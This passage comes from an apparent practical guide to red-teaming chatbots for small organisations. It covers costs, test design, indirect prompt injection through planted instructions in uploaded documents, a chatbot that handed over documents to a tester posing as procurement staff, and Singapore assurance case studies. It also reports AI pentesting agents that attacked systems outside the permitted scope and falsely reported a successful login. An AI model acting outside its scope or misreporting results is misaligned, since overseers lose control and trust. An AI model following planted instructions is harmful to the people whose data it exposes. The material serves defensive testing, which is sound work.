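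Few cost figures have been published for such runs, and the best come from research tools that invent new attacks, which is more than a small deployer needs. *AutoRISE* (2026) reports $115.85 in model fees for two runs totalling about 15 hours. Judging accounted for 54% to 72% of the fees because three models scored every reply. Testing one more target with the finished attacks cost only $1 to $3. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) reports that developing prompt-injection attacks cost about $20, plus a subscription to a coding agent. These fees are small compared with the cost of staff time, and a team that judges the replies itself avoids the largest fee.

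*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes three ways to send fewer requests. Its tester sends at most one light probe for a feature that the application seems to lack. It starts with plain requests and moves to more elaborate attacks only after a refusal. Once it has confirmed a fault, it stops looking for more of the same type. This last rule works well for a hard gate, where one failure is enough to fail the test, but not for a threshold such as 18 out of 20, because the team needs all 20 results to apply it.

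The most common weakness of a scan is that its attacks are generic. OWASP recommends adapting them to what would harm the particular application, and its example is getting a car dealer's chatbot to quote prices. If the scanner's report could describe any chatbot, nobody has adapted the attacks. A housing charity should see attempts to make its chatbot reveal other people's appointments or give false deadlines.

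### Writing prompts and trying things by hand

Staff have to write the prompts about the deployer's own subject. IMDA suggests 30 to 200, depending on the breadth of the topic. These should cover the questions that users ask most and those where a wrong answer would do most harm. IMDA also recommends adding spelling mistakes to some of the prompts. If time is short, staff can write a small set, have a language model draft variations, and check the results.

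Each factual question needs an expected answer. IMDA suggests breaking long answers into separate claims and calculating two scores:

- Precision is the number of correct claims in the reply divided by all the claims in the reply.
- Completeness is the number of correct claims in the reply divided by all the claims in the expected answer.

Suppose a full answer about an eviction notice has three parts: how many days the client has, when the count starts and where to send the reply. An assistant that gives the right number of days and the right address but omits when the count starts scores 100% for precision and 67% for completeness. Completeness matters as much as precision for this kind of advice, because the client could miss her deadline by counting from the wrong day.

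Staff who write test questions while looking at the help pages tend to borrow the pages' wording, which makes retrieval unrealistically easy. A sign of this problem is that the application does well on the staff's questions but poorly on questions from clients. Old emails and telephone notes, with personal details removed, are a better source of questions. An adviser should also check the expected answers against the law or policy. If an expected answer was copied from an outdated help page, an application that repeats the page's error would be marked correct.

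Prepared prompts test one message at a time, but many faults appear only in conversation. OWASP warns that a system may follow a rule in the first exchange and break it by the tenth. A manual session of an hour or two can test for such faults. Two or three people who know the users each play a different type of user, such as a tenant in a panic, a landlord posing as a tenant, or someone who writes in fragments, and follow up on answers as real users would.

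Test prompts do not have to be hostile. In late 2024, IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence had experts from nine Asian countries test language models in their own languages. The testers found that cultural bias was fairly common in everyday use as well as when they attacked the models.

Manual testers easily drift towards whatever is funniest. If the notes contain amusing examples but nothing about deadlines, somebody should assign the scope's high-rated risks to testers one by one. IMDA favours simple scoring, because people choose between "harmful" and "not harmful" more consistently than they apply a long scale. It also warns that the work can distress testers. Nobody should spend a whole afternoon writing messages about suicide, and testers should be free to decline that topic.

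### Uploads and tools

To test indirect injection, the team plants a harmless instruction in an uploaded document. The instruction should require output that the assistant would not produce merely by quoting the file, such as the answer to a small calculation. If the instruction is to calculate 17 times 23 and the reply contains 391, the model has almost certainly followed it. If the reply only mentions that the document contains a calculation, the model has processed the text but not followed the instruction.

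The team then looks in the log for the planted text. If the text reached the model and the model did not follow it, the application resisted that attempt. If the text never reached the model, perhaps because the software that reads PDFs dropped it, the attempt tested nothing and does not count as a pass. OWASP recommends checking this separately for documents that the application stores and retrieves later. It also recommends planting some instructions in documents that should rank low in a search, because retrieval can bring up unexpected passages. Afterwards, the team should delete the test documents and confirm that the application can no longer find them.

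Tools need a test that doesn't involve the model. NVISO showed why with a deliberately weak chatbot that could check the weather, fetch documents and send email. An ordinary user was supposed to have only the weather tool, but the program enforced this only by telling the model what each user was allowed to do. When a tester posing as a new member of the procurement team asked for a file of contract prices, the chatbot supplied a document. NVISO's tools returned only dummy data, but a real document store with the same design would have released a real document.

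The web supplier can find this fault by sending requests straight to the code that controls the tool. For a calendar, the supplier logs in as one fake client and sends a normal booking request, which should succeed. It then sends requests that each change one thing, such as the client's number, the date or the number of slots, and the code should reject every improper one. If the code also rejects the normal request, the supplier has probably made a mistake in the connection, and the other rejections don't show that the code's checks work. The supplier should also look at the calendar after each request, because faulty code can make a booking and still return an error message.

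### Reading the replies

Judging models make mistakes, so a person has to read every reported failure and a sample of the passes. In NVISO's first test, promptfoo reported that the chatbot had passed 93.33% of the cases. NVISO read the replies, found a failure the judging model had missed, and corrected the figure to 86.66%. Those percentages are consistent with a test of 15 cases, where one wrong verdict changes the score by almost seven points. When NVISO let promptfoo keep refining its attacks, the pass rate fell to 73.3%.

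Even a specialist's summary can mislead. Dheekonda and colleagues used their own agent to attack Llama Scout, a model from Meta, and reported that 85% of 674 attacks succeeded. That matches the 573 attacks they list as findings, but their breakdown of outcomes contains only 421 full or partial jailbreaks, or 62%. The other 152 findings equal the number scored as low severity, and the totals add up only if they counted these as refusals in the breakdown. A deployer who received such a report would need to read the low-severity replies before deciding which percentage to believe.

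Reviewers should agree on borderline cases before they divide up the work. If one marks twice as many failures as another on the same 20 replies, they are applying different rules.

### Automated against manual attacks

The main evidence that automation finds more faults comes from *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025). It analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people at 30 puzzles over 400 days on Crucible, a free website where players attack language models to find hidden text. Automated attackers succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%.

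These percentages show how often a person who took on a puzzle eventually solved it, however many attempts that took. They are not attack success rates in the usual sense, and only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. Much of automation's advantage probably comes from making more attempts, since automated sessions averaged 472.5 and manual ones 8.0. In one case, a program trying to reach a hidden database table failed 613 times before it succeeded.

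The comparison has other weaknesses. Players chose their own methods, and those able to write an attack program may have been better at the puzzles. Mulla and colleagues point out that players had little reason to automate a puzzle they could solve in minutes, so automation was more common on hard ones. The researchers also had to infer who was using a program from the number, timing and content of the messages. They counted any player who mixed the two methods on a puzzle as automated. Players who mixed methods solved 63.1% of their puzzles, while those who relied on programs alone solved 76.9%.

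A live application differs from a puzzle in ways that favour human testers. A puzzle player knows that a secret exists, and the website confirms when they have found it. If a housing assistant gives the wrong deadline, only someone who knows the right one will notice. Puzzles also leave out confused or distressed users. Mulla and colleagues, who also work for Dreadnode, recommend having people devise attacks and programs try the variations. This is sound advice for a small deployer, however large automation's advantage is. Testers can add a good attack from the manual session to the scanner the same afternoon.

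### AI agents as testers

Unlike a scanner, which follows a set procedure, an AI agent chooses its own next step. *AIRTBench* (Landers, 2025) tested language models on 70 Crucible puzzles. The leading models of the time solved the prompt-injection puzzles 49% of the time on average, often in minutes where people took hours or days. Even the best models succeeded less than 26% of the time on puzzles that required breaking into a system or reconstructing a model's data.

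The studies with hourly costs concern ordinary networks. Lin and colleagues compared agents with ten professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. One version of their agent, ARTEMIS, cost $18 an hour and another cost $59. They compared the $18 version's cost with $60 an hour for a professional, but the $59 version came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

Each version reported 11 faults within the first ten hours. Nine of the expensive agent's reports were valid (82%), compared with six of the cheap one's (55%). The cheap agent still cost less per valid fault, at about $30 against $66. But somebody had to identify its five false reports, which a charity without security staff may be unable to do. In one false report, ARTEMIS recorded a successful login with a default password when the website had only sent it back to the login page. Eight of the ten professionals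 made no false reports. The agents' hourly costs also leave out the wages of the person who watched them.

The cheapest agents cost even less, so price is no longer the main obstacle to using one. In Happe and Cito's tests, a two-hour run with two OpenAI models cost an estimated 23.28 on average, presumably in dollars. They ask whether such agents could serve small firms and non-profits that cannot afford human testers. Dunsin (2026), in *PentestChain*, reports no model fees for five test machines because model suppliers gave free allowances.

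Control is a bigger concern. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 testers eight hours to attack a test network. They paired the testers by experience and let one of each pair use an AI coding agent. Testers with the agent averaged 15.3 valid findings, and those without it averaged 5.6. However, 15 of the 20 with the agent attacked something outside the permitted scope, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. The same agent working alone made 22 findings, none of them on the network's internal machines, and went out of scope 73 times. It ran on a cheap model. A stronger one might get further, but it can also do more damage if it ignores the scope.

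A small deployer should therefore not point an unsupervised agent at anything that connects to another company's systems. If the deployer wants to use one, the web supplier should first block all outgoing connections from the staging copy except the one to the model. Written instructions to stay in scope are not enough, since all 20 testers with an agent had told it what the scope was.

### The invented charity's 40 hours

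The invented housing-advice charity planned 60 hours of work. It has spent 12 on the scope and reserved 10 for outside specialists, which leaves 38. The director rounds this up to 40.

That is tight, because the plan set aside no time for the staging copy, the scanner or a manual session. To save time, the adviser writes about 50 of the 200 test inputs and has a language model draft the rest as variations, which cuts the writing from 15 hours to 10. The staff also no longer read every reply. Of the 520 replies, 180 come from the tests for leaks and hidden instructions, and a text search can check these for the fake clients' names or the answer to a sum. The staff read only 20 of those 180, plus any that the search flags. With the other 340, that makes 360 replies, or 12 hours at two minutes each.

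| Task | Who does it | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Get permission; name the person who can stop the test | Director | 1 |
| Make the staging copy, create fake clients, turn on logging | Web supplier | 4 |
| Send 20 requests straight to the calendar code | Web supplier | 1 |
| Write the test inputs and expected answers | Adviser | 10 |
| Connect promptfoo, do a trial run, run the full set three times where the scope requires it | Web supplier | 3 |
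| Hold a 90-minute manual session | Adviser and a volunteer | 3 |
| Read the replies | Adviser 10, director 2 | 12 |
| Write up the results | Director | 6 |

The adviser reads the replies about deadlines and those to clients in distress, because nobody else at the charity can judge them. She spreads the distressing ones over several days. A short program submits the 30 test documents through the upload form.

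The calendar requests come early because they take an hour and the charity has set a hard gate for them. If one fake client can book in another's name, the assistant has failed, and the supplier can start the repair while the adviser is still writing questions. The director also limits model fees to $100. If the trial run suggests that the full set will cost more, the supplier first looks for a fault in the set-up, such as a scanner that keeps retrying after errors.

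## What outside tests have cost and found

Most of the public evidence on what a specialist adds to an organisation's own testing, and at what price, comes from Singapore. The AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists 30 outside tests of real applications, 17 from 2025 and 13 from 2026. The published studies are informative about hours and methods but contain very few results.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

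The 17 tests from 2025 were part of the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms between February and May of that year. About half of these organisations were based in Singapore, and the rest in eight other places, including Britain, Canada and Taiwan. The deployers included banks, a hospital, an airport and one volunteer group. The organisers accepted only technical tests, so a review of a deployer's policies did not count.

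The AI Verify Foundation explains that it and IMDA wanted to learn how deployers ranked their risks and how testers designed the work. They did not ask to see the results. This probably helped them recruit banks, but it also means nobody has published a tally of what the 17 tests found.

Only seven of the 17 tests used adversarial attacks, so much of the work was not red teaming. Those seven are the only ones a deployer worried about hostile strangers can draw on. Ten tests simulated unusual users or situations, nine used questions prepared for the particular application, and five used standard benchmarks, with some tests combining methods. Twelve of the applications served the deployer's own staff, and the most common concern was inaccuracy.

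Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of the deployer's and tester's combined time, spread over two to four weeks. A few took hundreds of hours. At an illustrative rate of $150 an hour, 50 to 100 hours would cost $7,500 to $15,000. Participants did not report model fees consistently, but the foundation thinks these fees were small.

Most testers used a few hundred test cases. Participants spent so long deciding what to test that they had little time left for testing, so this number should not be taken as a recommendation. Martin Saerbeck of AIQURIS, one of the testing firms, called running tests and computing numbers "the easy part".

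Thirteen of the 17 participants struggled to find or create suitable test data. Few deployers had a usable store of past questions, and confidentiality rules sometimes prevented testers from accessing existing data. Changi General Hospital had old patient records for testing its application, which summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up checks, but someone had to relabel the records before a program could use them.

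The hospital's tester, SoftServe, also used ordinary scripts to rely less on a judging model. The scripts compared the facts that the application had extracted from each report with the correct facts, then ran the extracted facts through the decision tree in the official medical guideline to see which recommendation should follow. The same method would suit a housing assistant's deadlines, since a short program can calculate the right date from the date on an eviction notice.

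### CheckMate: a volunteer group's scam checker

The closest match to a small charity is CheckMate, a volunteer-run service. Users forward the text of a suspicious message, a screenshot or a link through WhatsApp. An agent built on a language model then searches the web, opens pages and scans links until it is confident of its judgement. It drafts a report, which the system condenses into a short note for the user. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *On-demand Scam and Online Fact-checker Using Agentic Workflow*, CheckMate had handled more than 5,800 submissions.

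Advai, a British testing firm, examined the service for four kinds of failure: wrong verdicts in ordinary use, scam messages altered slightly to fool the agent, inputs that stop the service from replying, and harmful output. A false reassurance may be the most damaging, since users ask for help because they are already suspicious.

Advai worked in three stages:

1. It ran 450 benchmark prompts to get a first impression. Of these, 300 were prompt injections from a dataset called PINT, 100 came from another called BIPIA, and 50 were Advai's own.
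2. Its experts wrote 386 prompts aimed at CheckMate in particular, using text, images, and images with captions.
3. A language model generated 380 more prompts modelled on the experts' work. Advai ran these as 1,112 queries, or just under three per prompt, to estimate how often each kind of failure occurred.

That makes 1,216 different prompts. If Advai ran the first two sets only once, it sent 1,948 queries altogether.

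Checking CheckMate's replies was easier than checking those of most chatbots, because CheckMate sorts messages into categories. A simple text search could find the verdict in each reply and compare it with the correct one, which wouldn't work for an assistant that writes free-form advice. Other software checked for toxic language, an LLM judge checked for disinformation and harmful content, and people reviewed the results.

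Advai spent 6 hours connecting its tools to CheckMate, 115 on human evaluation and 16 building the system that generated prompts. Those 137 hours would cost $20,550 at an illustrative rate of $150 an hour (not Advai's own rate), or $8,220 at the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues used for a professional penetration tester. Neither figure includes the volunteers' time, which the foundation calls significant but does not quantify.

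Human evaluation took 115 hours, 84% of the total, while connecting the tools took less than a day. Advai used "human evaluation" for the stage in which its experts wrote their own attacks, so those hours probably include writing the 386 prompts as well as reading the replies. If all the time went on those prompts, each took about 18 minutes. A deployer that wants a lower price should therefore look first at how much of this work its own staff can do.

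The foundation reports that CheckMate "proved resilient to a variety of adversarial attack vectors". Readers cannot check this because the study gives no failure rates. It omits how many of the 386 expert prompts worked, how often an altered scam passed as genuine, and whether images fooled the agent more often than text. Advai designed the third stage to produce such rates, so it presumably has them. The foundation warns that publishing too much about an application's internal design helps attackers, which is a good reason to withhold the successful prompts but a much weaker reason to withhold their number.

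Two other conclusions have the same problem. One is that CheckMate's design protected it more than its choice of model did. The agent handles one message at a time, separates inputs and outputs for review, and has a narrow range of possible answers. A small team can copy these sensible precautions for little money. But the study does not describe testing the same design with another model, or the same model with a looser design, so it cannot show which mattered more.

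The other conclusion is that benchmark prompts were a poor guide to CheckMate's overall robustness. This would be useful to anyone considering a packaged scan, and it fits OWASP's advice to adapt attacks to the application. But without the scores, a reader cannot tell whether the benchmark made CheckMate look safer or weaker than it is.

### Larger tests and longer ones

Fourtitude, a systems integrator, sells a customer-service chatbot called Assure.ai to large companies and public agencies. Its concern was narrower, that a model trained abroad might not understand Malaysian law and custom on race, religion and culture. The tester, AIDX, lacked this local knowledge too, so Fourtitude supplied 68 seed questions covering 34 sensitive topics. AIDX ran the questions unchanged, then applied ten attack methods to each to produce 680 adversarial prompts.

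The work took about three weeks, and the AI Verify Foundation's *Assure.ai Customer Service Chatbot* (2025) itemises 11 days of it. Discussion and fixing the connection took three days, the planned tests took one, and further tests took another three. Fourtitude's questions greatly reduced the preparation, which suggests that a small deployer can save money by writing down its most worrying questions before the tester starts charging.

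AIDX put the same prompts to the application and to its base model, and reported that the application was safer. This comparison is useful because AIDX found an attack success rate hard to interpret alone. But the published chart shows disguised figures. People also reviewed only the high-risk replies with low safety scores, so they would have missed any offensive reply that the automatic judge wrongly passed. Fourtitude had also listed accuracy among its priorities, but the pilot did not test it.

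Changi Airport's tests were much larger. AskMax, the airport's public chatbot, answers questions about topics such as check-in, transport and shops. PRISM Eval, a Paris firm, sent it about 27,000 adversarial prompts in six categories, including hate, illegal activities and social engineering. The firm's software rewrote its attacks in response to the chatbot's answers. An LLM judge scored each reply from −2 (a complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information) and counted a score of 3 or more as a successful attack.

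The AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* reports that PRISM Eval spent about 50 hours on the test and the airport another 50. The chatbot's developer also needed about a week to connect the two systems. If that week was 40 hours, the total was 140, almost the same as Advai's time on CheckMate, but the airport's test covered nearly 14 times as many queries because a machine judged the replies. The airport's side also did most of the work. A quotation covers only the tester's hours, so a charity comparing quotations should also allow for the work on its own side.

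PRISM Eval measured how many steps its software needed on average to get an undesirable answer. There is no accepted standard for how many steps a public chatbot should withstand, so the airport judged the results by its own expectations. It has not published them. The software was designed mainly for bare models, and the foundation thinks the software needs more techniques suited to complete applications.

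A second firm, Guardrails AI, looked for invented answers, toxic language and needless refusals at the same airport. Its co-founder argues that catching a very rare failure takes about 10,000 prompts per risk, but the firm ran about 100 simulated conversations per topic here. It needed three or four rounds of adjustment before its automatic judges agreed with the criteria it had discussed with the airport. Early results also led the team to change its priorities halfway through, which it could not have done with a fixed list of tests. A deployer may therefore want to leave some hours unassigned until the first results arrive.

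The largest test was also among the cheapest. Verify AI sent about 160,000 queries to a multinational insurer's road-safety chatbot. The AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* (2025) reports that the insurer spent about 8 hours on the test and Verify AI about 38, and that fees for commercial models came to less than £1,000. At $150 an hour, Verify AI's time would cost about $5,700. A similar test would probably cost other deployers more, because Verify AI also trained several models to imitate the chatbot and suggest attacks, which the foundation says took substantial infrastructure.

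This study reports the clearest problems of any discussed here. The chatbot often invented facts, and it refused reasonable questions about safety. Many apparent errors in the accuracy test were actually refusals, which need a different fix. Verify AI saw only the chatbot's replies, not the passages the chatbot had retrieved, so it struggled to explain the invented facts. The foundation gives no rates for either fault. The study does not name the company, which may help explain why it is the frankest.

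Three studies from 2026 describe longer tests. MangaChat, a company with a social mission, runs a chatbot that helps children and teenagers talk about their emotions. The AI Verify Foundation's *Chatbot for Children and Youths* reports that AIDX spent about 20 days assessing it, only three of them running tests. AIDX needed five days to understand how conversations move from a first greeting to a possible crisis, and five more to turn official guidance into test scenarios. Its LLM judge was less reliable on replies that needed clinical judgement, so people reviewed all the automated results.

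Earlybird's accounting agents read invoices, match them to bank payments and remember earlier matches. Knovel Engineering spent 25 days testing them on about 100 documents, and Earlybird itself spent three days. The AI Verify Foundation's *Agents for Financial Accounting and Reporting* reports that the agents performed reliably in ordinary use and that attacks hidden in single documents did not affect later work. It is vaguer about memory, stressing the need for human oversight and layered checks without stating whether any attack succeeded.

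The third application, ST Engineering's AGILTrust, analyses news and other media for misinformation. The company spent 18 days on the test and AIDX spent 29. The company used seven of its days to define a bad analysis and compile examples. AIDX compared two commercial filters by their safety rate, the percentage of test cases that triggered none of the defined risks. The AI Verify Foundation's *AGILTrust* explains how to calculate the rate but does not report it for either filter. When the application returned an empty answer, AIDX could not always tell whether the model, the filter or the surrounding software had caused it.

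| Application | Test inputs | Tester's time | Deployer's time | Published findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckMate | 1,216 prompts | 137 hours | Not counted | "Resilient"; no rates |
| Fourtitude's Assure.ai | 68 questions, 680 attacks | 11 days itemised, including joint discussions | Not counted separately | Safer than the base model; disguised figures |
| Changi Airport's AskMax (PRISM Eval only) | About 27,000 prompts | About 50 hours | About 50 hours, plus a developer's week | No results |
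| Insurer's road-safety chatbot | About 160,000 queries | About 38 hours | About 8 hours | Frequent inventions and needless refusals; no rates |
| MangaChat | 1,070 benchmark prompts, plus other tests | About 20 days | Not counted | No rates |
| Earlybird | About 100 documents | 25 days | 3 days | Reliable in ordinary use; no rates |
| AGILTrust | Not stated | 29 days | 18 days | Safety rate measured but not published |

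The number of inputs in a test is a poor guide to its price. Automated tools can send 160,000 queries and grade the replies using less staff time than a careful study of 100 invoices. The expensive work is understanding the application, deciding what counts as a failure and reading difficult replies. A provider that advertises a huge number of prompts may have done little of this work.

The table also suggests that 60 to 100 hours is little time to test an application that can take actions. If the days were eight hours long, Earlybird's test took 224 hours. An assistant that only books appointments is much simpler than a set of accounting agents, but a deployer who plans for about 60 hours should still expect to leave some things untested.

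None of these studies used a neutral sample, because the deployers volunteered and both sides hoped to advertise their work. Any bias in such studies is probably towards applications that did well.

### Subsidised testing

IMDA and the foundation made the pilot permanent on 7 July 2025 as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Deployers can apply at any time. The organisers introduce accepted applicants to suitable testers, and the two sides agree on commercial terms themselves, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance*. Testing may last up to three months and must end in a published case study, according to *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in an OECD policy database.

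The case study does not have to include the results, which stay confidential between the deployer and the tester. The sandbox does not provide a software environment for the test, and a deployer that completes it does not receive a certificate or regulatory approval.

Small organisations face two obstacles. The first is that an application must add something new to what IMDA and the foundation already know. In July 2025 their examples included agents, data leakage and industries that the pilot had not covered. Another chatbot that answers common questions might not qualify. The invented housing-advice charity would have a better chance, because its assistant reads clients' documents and makes bookings.

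The second obstacle is money. IMDA and the foundation charge nothing for guidance or introductions, but testers may charge, especially if they have already done one test for free. In *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the AI Verify Foundation said only that the organisers were "working towards partial funding", with testing in Singapore as one condition. The programme's web page still lists "limited funding". A charity in Leeds might therefore get good advice and an introduction but no funding for the test.

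By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total matches the compendium's, so it appears to include the 17 applications from the pilot. Three deployers appear in both years, and CheckMate seems to be the only volunteer group. The programme is open to small organisations, but few have used it.

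The Datasphere Initiative's *AI Sandboxes and the Private Sector* (2026) counts 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries. Some programmes called sandboxes mainly offer contact with a regulator, so an applicant should first ask whether a scheme arranges technical tests. Britain has an £11 million fund for AI assurance, which means checking whether AI systems are trustworthy. The OECD says the fund pays for research, prototypes and pilot projects in eight industrial sectors, so a charity that only needs its chatbot tested is not an obvious candidate.

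### Students, volunteers and playbooks

*Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Dias's policy brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, examines why some organisations and countries have so little access to testing. It draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa, who described shortages of computing power, skills and money. Universities and civil-society groups that test other people's systems have trouble getting public funds. India initially set aside about $2 million for AI trust and safety and Brazil about $7 million, while Britain's national AI institute received $65 million in 2025.

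Some of the costs in the brief look higher than a small deployer's would be. Dias cites a Stanford benchmark that compared 30 models across 42 scenarios. It cost $38,001 in fees for commercial models and used about 19,500 hours of processor time. Someone testing one chatbot with a few hundred prompts may pay a few dollars.

Her example from India is more relevant. A team that wanted to test models for local forms of bias, such as caste discrimination, started from an existing English question set. Before running any tests, it had to remove or rewrite unsuitable questions, have people check the rest, translate everything into seven languages, check the translations and devise new measures. A charity whose clients speak several languages faces a smaller version of the same job, even if it uses a cheaper scanner.

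Volunteers can do part of that job well, because they may know the languages and the users better than a security firm. Humane Intelligence and UNESCO have published a free playbook, *Red Teaming artificial intelligence for social good*, with step-by-step instructions for running an exercise. In Latin America, Somos Civic Lab is developing a method for first teaching policymakers and affected communities about AI, then bringing them together to deliberate, and finally inviting the companies responsible to improve their systems. NIST, the American standards agency, used red teaming and other methods to test seven applications in its public programme, ARIA.

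These efforts have practical limits. A playbook explains how to test, but the organisation still needs someone to set up a staging copy and read its logs. Programmes such as ARIA examine only a handful of applications, so a deployer cannot count on being included. An invitation to improve a product does not oblige anyone to fix it. Volunteers need the same protection from distressing material as staff, and they should work only with fake client records.

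University clinics in some countries also offer non-profits and small public bodies free computer security help from supervised students. A clinic could test the invented charity's calendar and access keys, which takes ordinary security skills. For the assistant itself, the charity should ask whether the supervisor has tested an LLM application before. Clinics suit planned tests better than urgent ones because students work to an academic timetable, and a fault found in the last week of term may have to wait for a new group who have never seen the application.

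Free help will probably remain scarce. *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (Singapore Economic Development Board, 2026) quotes the AI Verify Foundation as saying that technical testers are in short supply even for paying customers. Dias worries that overly demanding professional standards could drive testers in poorer countries out of business.

### One test for many customers

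Many small deployers use the same product, so one test could serve them all. Five of the pilot's 17 applications, including Fourtitude's, were meant for the supplier's business customers. Fullpath, which supplied the Chevrolet dealership's chatbot, estimated that several hundred other dealers were using it. If 300 dealers had split the cost of a test as large as CheckMate's, at $150 an hour, each would have paid $68.50.

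The supplier is the natural buyer of such a test because it has more money and better access to the code than its customers do. Assurance firms complain that deployers are not hiring independent testers, according to Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust*. Some faults also affect every customer. The AI Verify Foundation's *Ultra mAinds x AIQURIS x AIDX* (2025) reports that when testers examined ultra mAInds' document-search platform, some translations failed intermittently with no clear pattern. A single customer might have dismissed one such failure as a fluke.

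A shared test can cover the software that all customers use, such as the program that opens uploaded files, the standard filters and the barrier between customers' data, but not what each customer adds. Assure.ai, for example, checks messages against each client's policies and draws its answers from that client's documents. A test with a telephone company's documents would not show whether a water company's chatbot quotes the right tariff.

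The supplier also controls what its customers learn. In the Singapore sandbox, the results belong to the builder or deployer and the tester, so a supplier could publish a flattering case study and withhold the failures from the organisations that rely on its product. Even a shared result can go out of date without customers noticing, as NEDA says happened with Tessa.

Customers can avoid some of these problems by buying the test together. The invented charity has set aside $1,500 for outside specialists, which buys 10 hours at $150 an hour. Suppose nine other charities use the same web supplier's upload form and booking code, and each contributes the same amount. Together they can buy 100 hours of work on the shared software, and all ten receive the full findings. Each charity still tests its own pages and instructions, and the supplier agrees to tell all ten before it changes the shared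 code.

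## What a number of attempts can show

Suppose the invented housing-advice charity uploads 30 documents with hidden instructions and its assistant follows none of them. The charity has passed its hard gate of zero known failures. But if the assistant would follow the instructions in one such document in 20, a test of this size would still find no failures 21% of the time. The charity can use a pocket calculator to work out what its result does and doesn't rule out.

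### The arithmetic of a clean test

Suppose for now that every attempt has the same chance, p, of producing a failure and that no attempt affects another. Each attempt then has a 1 − p chance of producing no failure, so the chance that n attempts produce none is (1 − p)^n. If p is 5%, the chance that 30 attempts produce no failures is 0.95^30, or 21%.

The tester knows the number of attempts, n, and wants to estimate p, the chance that any one attempt succeeds. After a clean test, in which every attempt fails, the usual approach is to find the largest p that would still produce a clean test at least 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which statisticians call the 95% upper bound.

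Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three. After n clean attempts, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 1.5% for 200 attempts and 6% for 50. The exact figure for 50 is 5.8%.

If some attempts fail, the upper bound is the highest failure rate p that would still give at least a 5% chance of seeing so few failures. This is called the Clopper–Pearson bound, and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proves that it falls below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time.

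| Attempts | Upper bound after no failures | Upper bound after one failure | Chance of catching a weakness that works 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 39% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.3% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.05% | Over 99.9% |

If the assumptions hold, a tester who always calculates the bound this way will set it below the true rate at most one time in 20. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that this particular application's rate is below the bound, since that chance also depends on what the tester knew beforehand. Nor is the bound an estimate of the true rate, which may be zero.

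Most testers in Singapore's 2025 pilot used a few hundred cases. If 300 cases all test one risk and none produces a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. If the tester spreads them evenly over six risks, each risk gets 50 cases and a bound of 5.8%.

### A published error about 10,000 prompts

In a guest article in the AI Verify Foundation's report on the pilot, Guardrails AI co-founder Safeer Mohiuddin writes that catching a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts per risk. IMDA repeats the 10,000 figure in a footnote to its Starter Kit.

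The figure is wrong. At a failure rate of 0.01%, the chance that 10,000 prompts produce no failures is 0.9999^10,000, or 37%, so the test has a 63% chance of catching the failure. The number of prompts needed for a confidence level c at a failure rate p is ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p), which gives about 30,000 for 95% confidence and about 92,100 for 99.99%.

The mistake probably came from dividing 1 by 0.0001. That gives the number of prompts that will produce one failure on average, but some tests of that size will produce two or three failures and others none. A test of 10,000 prompts has a 99.99% chance of catching a failure only if it occurs at least 0.092% of the time, about nine times as often as in Mohiuddin's example.

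Mohiuddin and IMDA used the figure to argue that blind brute-force testing is impractical. The correct number strengthens their argument, since reading 92,100 replies at two minutes each would take 3,070 hours. The error matters more if a provider uses it to sell a 10,000-prompt test as giving near certainty.

The same article suggests reporting simulation test results in the form "1 critical per 5K runs". Showing with 95% confidence that an application fails no more often than that would take about 15,000 runs without a critical failure. With Guardrails AI's roughly 100 conversations per topic at Changi Airport, the same confidence could at best be reached for a failure rate of no more than 3% on each topic.

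### The attacker's side

An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt has probability p of working, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. A deployer who reads that the application resisted 99% of attempts may not expect this.

The upper bound is the failure rate at which n attempts would all come out clean only 5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker with n tries would succeed at least once 95% of the time. A clean test of 200 attempts therefore cannot rule out a weakness that an attacker would have a 95% chance of finding in 200 tries.

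One remedy is to limit the number of tries. If the application suspends a visitor after five suspicious messages, an attack that works 1% of the time succeeds within five tries only about 5% of the time. Attackers can open new sessions, so the limit works best where users have to log in.

The 87% figure depends on every attempt having the same 1% chance of success. A 1% average could also come from 100 different attacks, of which 99 never work and one always does. Repeating one attack chosen at random would then have a 99% chance of never working, while trying all 100 once would be certain to succeed. A report should therefore state which attacks worked and how often each one did, as well as the overall rate.

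### Why the true risk may exceed the bound

The invented charity runs its 30 documents three times each, for 90 attempts. If the attempts were independent and none fooled the assistant, the bound would be 3.3%. But if each document either always fools the assistant or never does, the second and third runs add no information, and the bound stays at 9.5%.

The true figure is probably somewhere between the two. Survey statisticians make a rough correction for this problem by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per document and r, between 0 and 1, measures how alike those runs are. If r is 0.5, the 90 attempts count as about 45 independent ones, and the bound is 6.4%. The same problem arises when a language model drafts prompts as variations on a few originals. A report that mentions 1,000 attempts should also give the number of different inputs.

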